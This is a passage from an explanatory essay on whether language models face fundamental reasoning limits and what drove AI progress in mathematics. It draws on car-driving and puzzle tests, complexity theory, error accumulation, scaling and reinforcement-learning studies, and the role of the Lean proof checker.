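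### Driving between cones

A test from September 2026 shows several kinds of failure in one place. Aditya Ramabadran, Simon Mahns and Tobias Gessler let four general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a short course of cones in an empty car park. The models received camera images and measurements from the car, then sent commands for steering, speed and duration, which separate driving software carried out. Auto.cz's *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle* gives the best result for each model, out of up to three attempts:

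| Model | Share of the course completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% |

According to 4troxoi.gr's *Έβαλαν το ChatGPT να οδηγήσει αυτοκίνητο*, Grok misread the scene, taking a gap between two boundary cones for a gate, and drove straight off the course. GPT-5.6 Sol invented a rule that a cone's colour showed which side of the course it was on, ignoring a warning in the instructions that it didn't. Several models also steered too little because they couldn't work out how much steering a bend needed. That looks more like a lack of the knowledge that drivers pick up by practice and seldom write down.

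Astra completed only 49% of the course on its first attempt. In its own assessment, it had driven too fast on the straight and reacted too late to the next bend, so it drove more slowly and turned earlier on its second attempt. This time it finished the course of about 135 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, at an average of 1.5 kilometres per hour. Auto.cz reported that Astra processed a new image only every five or six seconds, while the software in the car is designed to update 20 times per second.

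Eleven runs on one course are too few to rank the models reliably. But Astra learned from its own mistake in a physical task that, according to Auto.cz, it had not been specially trained for. The other three models are also from 2026, so failures of this kind were still common among strong systems that autumn.

### Games with unknown rules

People also use common sense to understand unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, has a system play small games without telling it the rules or the goal. The system has to try things, see what changes, and work out how to win. It might discover, for example, that touching one object opens a door elsewhere. A system scores higher if it solves a game in fewer moves. People can solve every game.

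When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. In September the Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differed because the first was obtained with a standard harness, the same for every company's model, while the second used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the record of earlier moves and results that it can consult.

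The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, and the Foundation treats it that way. The 99.9% score is at least as relevant to what an AI system can do, since people also take notes when they learn a complicated game. The gap between the scores suggests that many of Astra's remaining failures came from losing track of what it had already found out, rather than from being unable to discover the rules.

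Either score is good evidence that current systems can learn unfamiliar rules. But these games respond to every move, so a system can test an idea and drop it if it's wrong. The car wash question gives no such feedback when a system overlooks the car.

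## Do theory and experiments show a ceiling on what language models can reason through?

The next version of a language model may pass a test that the current one fails, but some people argue that certain kinds of reasoning are permanently out of reach for language models, or even for all machines. The oldest arguments rely on theorems from the 1930s. Newer ones use mathematical results about neural networks, or experiments in which models fail as problems get longer.

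### Gödel, Church and Turing

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a formal system can't settle every question about whole numbers if it is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), can express basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program could list. For any such system S, he constructed a statement G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which is the opposite of G. Since S is consistent, it never proves G, so G is true. Gödel's second theorem is that S can't prove its own consistency.

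In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it follows from given axioms. Turing did so by showing that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, then loops forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if it is "loops". The predictor would be wrong about that program. Because no program can decide every case in first-order logic, a resolution prover may search forever when a statement doesn't follow from its axioms.

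These theorems limit every machine prover and, in the same way, any mathematician who works from fixed axioms. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people have an advantage because they can see that G is true even though S can't prove it. Their argument also requires that people can recognise the consistency of any system that supposedly matches their own reasoning. Gödel's argument only shows that G is true *if* S is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too.

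Consistency can be very hard to recognise. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms he had published for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. A program that matched everything mathematicians could ever prove might be far too complicated for anyone to judge whether it was consistent. Nobody has established that human minds can always recognise consistency, so the theorems don't show that people can prove anything a machine can't.

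### Answering at once and working in steps

A lower ceiling could come from the design of language models. Nearly all are transformers, networks that produce each new token by passing the text through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different parts of the text. The number of layers is fixed, so the network can't use more of them to process a longer question.

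Researchers compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as "and", "or" and "not". TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve if they can also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow with the input length *n*, but no faster than a polynomial such as *n*² or *n*³. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on the pair's earlier proof that a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0.

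Tracking a series of swaps is probably outside TC0. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and someone swaps the first and second, then the second and fifth, then the first and third. The order becomes BACDE, then BECDA, then CEBDA. To answer immediately, a network has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It could merge the swaps in pairs and keep merging the results in pairs, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. With this method, a long enough list needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers allows. Nobody knows a method that avoids this growth, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

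If the model writes down the order after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses a chain of thought that records partial results in this way.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer that writes about *n* intermediate steps for an input of *n* tokens can track swaps and any other process with a fixed number of possible states. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that ordinary computer programs can solve in polynomial time. A very short chain adds little. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, list a result that a transformer with about log *n* steps, or roughly 20 for an input of a million tokens, is still inside TC0.

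The proof for P makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer can't store the whole tape, so it writes a record of each move instead. To find the current symbol, it adds up the past movements to get the machine's position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then. The transformer generates one step of text for each step of the machine.

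### What the theorems assume

The ceiling for models that answer without writing out intermediate steps depends on the conjecture that TC0 does not equal P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta note is unproved. If the two were equal, writing out steps would add nothing in principle. The ceiling also assumes that the network's numbers have limited precision, with the number of digits growing no faster than log *n*.

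The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length. If each round of merging took one layer, a model with 100 layers could in principle combine far more swaps than anyone would type. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem, which showed that, under certain assumptions, a transformer can't check whether nested brackets match in texts of every length. The theorem doesn't rule out a small transformer doing so up to a given length. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), increasing the number of layers even slightly as inputs get longer would probably take transformers beyond TC0, whereas making the layers wider at any practical rate would not.

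The positive result about P depends on two assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised kind of attention, which weights some places in the text equally and ignores the rest, and they slightly change how the network rescales its numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a newer proof that transformers with the usual kind of attention can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write. Even a polynomial number of steps can be too many to be practical, since *n*³ is a billion steps for an input of 1,000 tokens.

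More importantly, the result shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. For example, in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small transformer on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. It solved 99.9% of new scrambled boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on an already solved board, and gave its first mistakes a probability of over 97%.

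Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training solutions probably never started from a board that close. The network had produced the last few moves of thousands of harder puzzles, but it hadn't learned to start from such a position. A larger or deeper network trained on the same solutions might well have the same problem. Adding some easy boards to the training set would be an obvious remedy.

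### Multiplication and altered school problems

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested whether language models could correctly combine many simple steps, such as the single-digit products, carries and sums in multiplication. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data instead of applying a general method.

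The TC0 result can't explain these failures, because multiplication of two numbers is in TC0. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) also disputes the idea that transformers lack the power to combine simple functions. Raju and Netrapalli argue that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long task until the model produces a wrong token. They tested Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on repeated multiplication and addition, and on reversing a list, which involves hardly any calculation. The same formula described the errors on both tasks. This suggests that task length causes much of the error, although they also found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic.

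Later models did much better at multiplication. In September 2024 Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, reported that OpenAI's o1 handled numbers of up to about nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four digits. A model that can run code doesn't need to multiply in text.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested a different weakness in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 school word problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Most models' scores fell, but the best models' scores fell very little. Adding an irrelevant remark to the problems lowered scores much more, by up to 65%, and by about 17 percentage points for o1-preview. In one problem, the remark was that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

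Critics replied that chance could explain much of the variation when only the names and numbers changed. If a model answers each question correctly with probability 90%, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, so two versions of the test could easily differ by five or six points. They also pointed out that the new problems tended to have larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. Neither point explains the effect of the irrelevant remarks, which is better evidence of a real weakness.

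Nobody seems to have published GSM-Symbolic results for the newest models. The closest recent evidence is from Humanity's First Exam, where the top models were nearly always right on a single try but less consistent across close variants. This weakness is much smaller than it was in 2024.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks, and taking people across a river in a small boat.

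The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, giving each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy on every puzzle eventually dropped to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at eight disks, which take 255. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, even though most were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution method didn't help.

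In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found a serious error in the river test. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues counted those cases as failures. Lawsen also objected that the Hanoi test required the models to write out every move. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a firm result.

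Lawsen's point about length is less convincing as a full explanation. By his own estimate, the limit of 64,000 tokens left room for 12 or 13 disks, while most models failed before nine. He suggests that they stopped early to keep their answers short, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Writing the standard recursive program also tests something different from carrying out the moves, since a model may be recalling the program from its training data, where it is very common.

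Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They let the model solve Hanoi a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but it still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving back and forth without finishing. On solvable river puzzles, however, the model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The replication supports Apple's result for Hanoi but removes most of its evidence from the river puzzle.

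### How errors add up

Small error rates add up over any long task, as they do over a long proof. With 99% accuracy per step and independent errors, a model completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has used such arithmetic to argue that models writing one token at a time are doomed.

The arithmetic assumes that the model can't correct an error. Suppose that a check after each step catches 90% of mistakes, never rejects a correct step, and makes the model redo any step it rejects. The chance that a wrong step survives falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. A proof checker would raise that chance further.

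Voting can also help. If three copies attempt each step independently and the majority decides, the result is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong. If each copy is 99% accurate, the chance of this is at most 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The system would then complete 100 steps correctly 97% of the time. Real copies of a model share some weaknesses, so the gain is usually smaller.

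In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant reported that a system of this kind had solved Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system prompted a small language model for one move at a time and chose each move by vote. *LEAD* (2026) also studies such isolated steps, in which the model sees only the current position, not the long record of its earlier moves. Cognizant's result is strong evidence that Apple's tests didn't find a ceiling for systems built from language models. It is weaker evidence about a single model working alone, because the designers supplied the structure that kept errors from accumulating.

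Errors within a single answer aren't independent either. Raju and Netrapalli found that the usual formula, in which accuracy falls by the same factor with every step, fits their data badly. In their own formula, accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks and then drops steeply. One simple case of it is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−*k*/*c*²),

where *c* is the length of the task and *k* depends on the model and the prompt. The table applies both formulas to Hanoi, choosing the constants so that each gives 97% for five disks. It is an illustration, not a fit to Apple's results.

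| Disks | Moves | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if errors accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 57% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 19% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.3% |

The last column looks like the collapse that Apple reported, although nothing special happens at any particular size. Raju and Netrapalli tested eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. The formula usually fitted well, but it failed completely in one case. The formula also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12.

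*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and again found sharp drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. The paper treats an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching and a gradual one as a sign of genuine reasoning. But it also explains that small errors add up to a sharp drop in the Tower of Hanoi. A careful person writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks by hand might well make a mistake too, so the shape of the curve can't distinguish pattern matching from reasoning.

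### Limits reported in 2026

Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey of August 2026 contains no theorem that limits what transformers can compute with unlimited intermediate steps, beyond the limits that apply to all computers. Some recent theorems instead give a minimum number of steps for particular problems, which shows that certain answers need a lot of inference compute.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies some failures as "fundamental", meaning that they usually come from the design of language models. Its examples include poor working memory and human-like biases. But it also traces the biases partly to training text and to feedback from biased people, both of which developers can change. So calling a failure fundamental doesn't show that later models will have it too.

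Simple experiments can still find limits. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asks models to count repeated items in a list. One leading model was almost always exactly right up to 317 items, then failed within a narrow range of list lengths. Changing the punctuation between items could move a model's limit severalfold. In 77 models that can run with or without extended reasoning, using it typically took 224 times as many tokens, but the median improvement was zero. Counting is in TC0, so this failure must come from what the models learned or how precisely they carry it out.

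Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) make the most direct recent claim of a ceiling, in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. In the programming language Prolog, a program consists of facts and rules. For example, the rule `p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).` means that p holds for X and Y if q holds for Y and X, and s holds for X. A model had to decide whether a statement followed from a program. Only one rule could produce each conclusion, so the model never had to choose between rules. In the hardest problems, the longest chain had 22 rules, and the program was about 62,000 tokens long.

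All eight models did well on short chains, but most scored close to chance on chains longer than ten rules. GPT-5.5 was the best and still fell to 67% at a depth of 20. Half of the statements were provable, so a model that knew 34% of the answers and guessed the rest would score the same. Many models answered "unprovable" more often as the problems grew. At a depth of 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave that answer for 97 of 100 provable statements, claiming that support was missing when it was there. Correct answers often had bad reasons too. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements at this depth, but the missing fact appeared in only 34 of the summaries of its reasoning.

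Longer chains also came with longer programs, so the researchers then tested four open-weight models on programs of equal length. Average accuracy fell from 86% when the answer was a stated fact to 68% when it required a chain of ten rules. The same models had looked up stated facts correctly 99% of the time in much shorter programs, so both longer text and deeper reasoning made the task harder.

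This is good evidence of a weakness in mid-2026 models, but not of a permanent ceiling. Merrill and Sabharwal list reasoning with rules of this general kind among the problems that a transformer can solve with a polynomial number of written steps. The experiment capped most models' output at 64,000 tokens, barely more than the length of the largest programs, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues say that a higher limit might raise the scores. But only the Qwen3.5 models failed mainly by running out of tokens, so the cap probably doesn't explain most of the errors. The researchers didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The models also had to work through the rules themselves, although an ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problem in about half a second.

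## Did scale alone close the gap in mathematics, and will the same method work elsewhere?

A language model that can run a Prolog interpreter doesn't have to follow a chain of 22 rules by itself. If it passed the test that way, some researchers would credit the model for calling the interpreter when needed, and others would credit the interpreter. People disagree similarly about the proofs of 2026. Some attribute them to bigger neural networks and more computation, while others think companies finally added something the networks lacked.

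### The case for scale

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's error in predicting text, known as the loss. The loss fell smoothly as the models, their training data and the compute grew together. It was roughly proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about 0.89.

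The scaling hypothesis is the claim that a large enough network will learn to reason, because reasoning helps it predict. For example, a network that could work out who committed the murder would be better at predicting the last page of a detective story. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". He pointed out that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. The psychologist Gary Marcus quotes the exchange in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* because Hao cast him as Hinton's main opponent.

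Supporters of scale often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, but its claim covers more than making models larger. Sutton described how, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs built on human knowledge lost to "general methods that leverage computation", by which he meant search and learning. A prover that searches through a thousand possible proofs therefore follows his advice even if its model has no more parameters.

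Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they learn by imitating what people wrote, whereas he wants systems that act and learn from the consequences. AlphaProof is a better example because it learned from Lean's checks of its own proof attempts, although its training began with human text and proofs.

Many companies also changed what they were scaling. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus recalls that Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, suggested in November 2024 that new scaling laws might apply to inference compute. Marcus took this as a concession that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, was no longer enough.

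Pretraining kept improving, however. *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures showing how the perplexity of its models had changed over time. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure of how fast AI is advancing. It measures prediction well, but a lower perplexity could come from better data or design as well as from scale. It also doesn't show how much better the model has become at proving theorems.

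### What the critics think is missing

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need symbols, meaning variables and explicit rules that work for any input. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (July 2024), he compared a language model to a times table. A table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give 13 × 14, while a multiplication rule can. He added that language models generalise a little beyond what they have seen. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus also reject the idea that "scaling is all you need" and say large networks still struggle to reason reliably with symbols.

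The Riemann proof didn't change Gary Marcus's mind. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but compares it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a special-purpose feat of brute force that led to little else. He gives much of the credit to Alpöge, Lean and Mathlib.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks machines need world models, which predict what will happen in the physical world and let a system plan accordingly. When Elon Musk said the Riemann proof showed that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied on 22 November 2026 by asking why, in that case, no car could yet drive itself everywhere a person can, when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*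 (2026) quotes a reader's reply that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

The reply is fair, but a large gap in experience remains. Seventeen years of waking life come to about 100,000 hours. LeCun says car companies have billions of hours of driving data. If he's right, the machine has had at least 10,000 times as much experience. This is decent evidence that current methods learn inefficiently. That inefficiency matters less in mathematics, where a machine can easily generate and check its own practice problems.

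François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in a 2019 paper as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. On this view, a prover that has practised on 80 million statements may be very skilled without being very intelligent. Chollet favours combining neural networks with a search for programs that solve the task.

Chollet's first set of puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, directly tested whether scale alone was enough. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and the much stronger GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough and wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on some of the public puzzles, which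 may account for part of the gain.

### Separating the ingredients

Between the models that failed at proofs and those that succeeded, developers improved pretraining, added reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, let models reason for longer, connected them to proof checkers, and ran many copies together. Nobody seems to have published a study that adds these changes one by one to a system that proves research-level theorems. But useful comparisons exist for school contests, many of them on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

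| What changed | Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | DeepSeek's base model and R1-Zero, AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 71.0% |
| A larger base model, with similar reinforcement learning | Qwen with 32 billion parameters and R1-Zero with 671 billion, AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 71.0% |
| More attempts | R1-Zero, one answer and the majority of 64, AIME 2024 | 71.0% | 86.7% |
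| Lean's error messages | Goedel-Prover-V2, up to 32 attempts per problem, PutnamBench | 43 problems | 57 problems |

GPT-4.5 comes closest to a test of scale alone. OpenAI presented it in February 2025 as a larger model with much more pretraining and no long chain of thought. It scored about four times as high as GPT-4o on a mathematics exam, so scale clearly helped. But OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3% on the same exam.

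R1-Zero shows most clearly what the training signal can do, because DeepSeek took an existing base model and added only reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on whether the final answer was right. But R1-Zero also learned to write much longer chains of thought, so the 55-point gain comes partly from more inference compute.

Even in pretraining, results depend on the data as well as the model's size. DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 trained on a large collection of mathematical web pages, scored 36.2% on a standard set of contest problems, compared with 33.6% for Google's earlier 540-billion-parameter Minerva. Jiang and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath as a reason to train models specifically on mathematics, but warn that such results depend on each developer's own tests.

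The progress can't sensibly be divided into percentages for each ingredient, because the ingredients depend on one another. Without pretraining, a model would get practically nothing right, and reinforcement learning would have no successes to strengthen. The comparison between Qwen and R1-Zero suggests that a better base model improves more from the same kind of training, although the two differed in data as well as size.

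The evidence is much more limited for research problems. In First Proof's October round, one harness that used GPT-6 Astra outscored Astra alone, while another scored lower. Adding agents can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the designers organise them. The effect of Alpöge's guidance is even harder to isolate. Marcus thinks current AI couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis by itself, which is plausible but untested.

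Scale therefore looks insufficient without a new training signal. It provided the base for the other methods, which also used huge amounts of computation, as Sutton would have expected.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

R1-Zero could have improved because it learned new mathematics or because it learned to use abilities its base model already had. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to distinguish these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

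The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more likely to find solutions already within their reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend that range.

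An invented example shows how reinforcement learning can raise a model's score on a single attempt but lower it over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40. On a single attempt, the average score rises from 2% to 54%. But with 256 independent attempts at each problem, the base model would solve 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99% of the problems, while the trained model would solve 60%.

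Counting any correct answer can also reward guessing. On the AIME, a program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand to guard against this. In a reply, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if a language model judged both its reasoning and its answer correct. By that measure, the trained model kept an advantage even with many attempts.

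Other replies challenged the training itself. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that its base model never solved, however many attempts the base model was given. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for combining two of them. It could then also combine more than two. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to put known skills together in new ways.

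Some apparent gains from reinforcement learning have little to do with learning from correct answers. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training with random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Other researchers later found signs that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. A gain on one family of models is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

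The distinction between new and existing ability is also less clear for long proofs. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, and a base model has a 10% chance of proving each one. It would produce the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each chance to 90%, the model would succeed about 35% of the time. In one sense the base model could already produce the proof, but in practice it almost certainly would not have done so without the training.

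### Is a model with Lean the hybrid that critics wanted?

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with a program that follows explicit rules. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is a clear example. Its network suggests extra points or lines to add to a geometry problem, and its symbolic program deduces what follows. On a test of 30 olympiad problems, the symbolic program solved 14 by itself and 25 with the network's suggestions, while GPT-4 alone solved none. Shiven Sinha and colleagues then showed that a good combination of purely symbolic methods could solve 21. At that point Marcus had a strong case for symbolic methods, at least in geometry.

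A year later, Gemini Deep Think solved the geometry problem at the 2025 Olympiad in ordinary prose, without a symbolic geometry program. The hybrid design solved such problems before general models could, but it wasn't the only way to solve them.

In 2025 Marcus also counted language models that call outside programs, such as o3, as neurosymbolic. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it covers nearly every current chatbot, since most can run code. By that definition Marcus is right that hybrids won, but this doesn't show whether the language model or the outside program found the ideas. Supporters of scale have similarly stretched the term "scaling" to include reinforcement learning and inference compute.

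The order of events is more informative. In three cases the argument came before its Lean version, so the language models probably found the main ideas without Lean. Claude wrote up its August result on zeta zeros as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it, according to Anthropic. It worked on the Lean version during that check. OpenAI's agents had their Navier–Stokes argument before Astra formalised it. In Schmitt's project of December 2025, The Decoder reports, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro supplied proofs, and Claude Code and ChatGPT 5.2 produced the Lean versions.

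These models may still have learned from Lean during training, since the companies haven't published full details. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, is a better test because its developers used a language model instead of Lean to grade its proofs. The grader learned from proofs that experts had marked, and another model checked whether the faults it reported were real. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam. Solutions to both were already public, so the scores may somewhat overstate the model's ability. But they suggest that a model can learn to write olympiad-level proofs without a symbolic checker.

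Lean may have played a larger part in the search for the Riemann proof. The agents found the argument on 15 November, and Alpöge released 17.4 million lines of Lean five days later. At the speed of Claude's Fermat formalisation, that much code would take about 15 days. Either the agents wrote three times as fast, or they wrote much of the code while still looking for the proof. In the second case, they could have used Lean to reject bad lemmas.

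Marcus also stresses the value of Mathlib, which has more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people wrote over many years. In their statement in Mint, the verifiers confirm that the Riemann code uses no other outside library directly. But two million lines would be less than two days' output for the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. This comparison undervalues Mathlib, because its contributors wrote more carefully and its code presumably helped Claude learn Lean. Still, it's hard to argue that the library's size made the proof possible.

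Purely symbolic programs also still beat language models on some problems. On the Lean community's forum (January 2026), Shreyas Srinivas wrote that modern AI had been "next to useless" in the Equational Theories Project, while classical provers excelled. The project set out to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, for example whether *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* guarantees that brackets don't matter in a sum. These roughly 22 million questions suit symbolic search because each is short and precise. However, most of the work took place in late 2024, before the recent advances in language models.

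The November result on Navier–Stokes shows how much a proof can depend on conventional software. Alpöge and Buckmaster claim in a 79-page paper that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, the proof relies on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and Buckmaster hadn't yet released. Outsiders can't check the proof without it.

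Marcus is therefore right that a reliable symbolic component matters, especially for proofs too long for people to check. Hindustan Times describes Lean as "hyper-literal and remorseless", in contrast to the statistical models whose work it checks. But the proofs that networks first wrote in prose are strong evidence that they can find long and original arguments on their own.

### Does mathematical training help elsewhere?

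In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says that by the time models mastered the AIME in late 2024, they already had more raw cognitive ability than everyday engineering and business require. He says they lacked specialist knowledge, context and know-how in other fields, and that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". This explains why a brilliant model might do poor work for a company whose customers it knows nothing about, but not the car wash mistake, which takes no inside knowledge to avoid.

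Williams considers the opposite possibility, that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who says that proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a company's tax. Tax is less of a counterexample than it seems, because software can check the arithmetic and many of the rules, though it can't easily check whether a dinner was really for business.

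In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested transfer more directly by comparing more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, other kinds of reasoning, and general tasks such as following instructions. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics improved little elsewhere.

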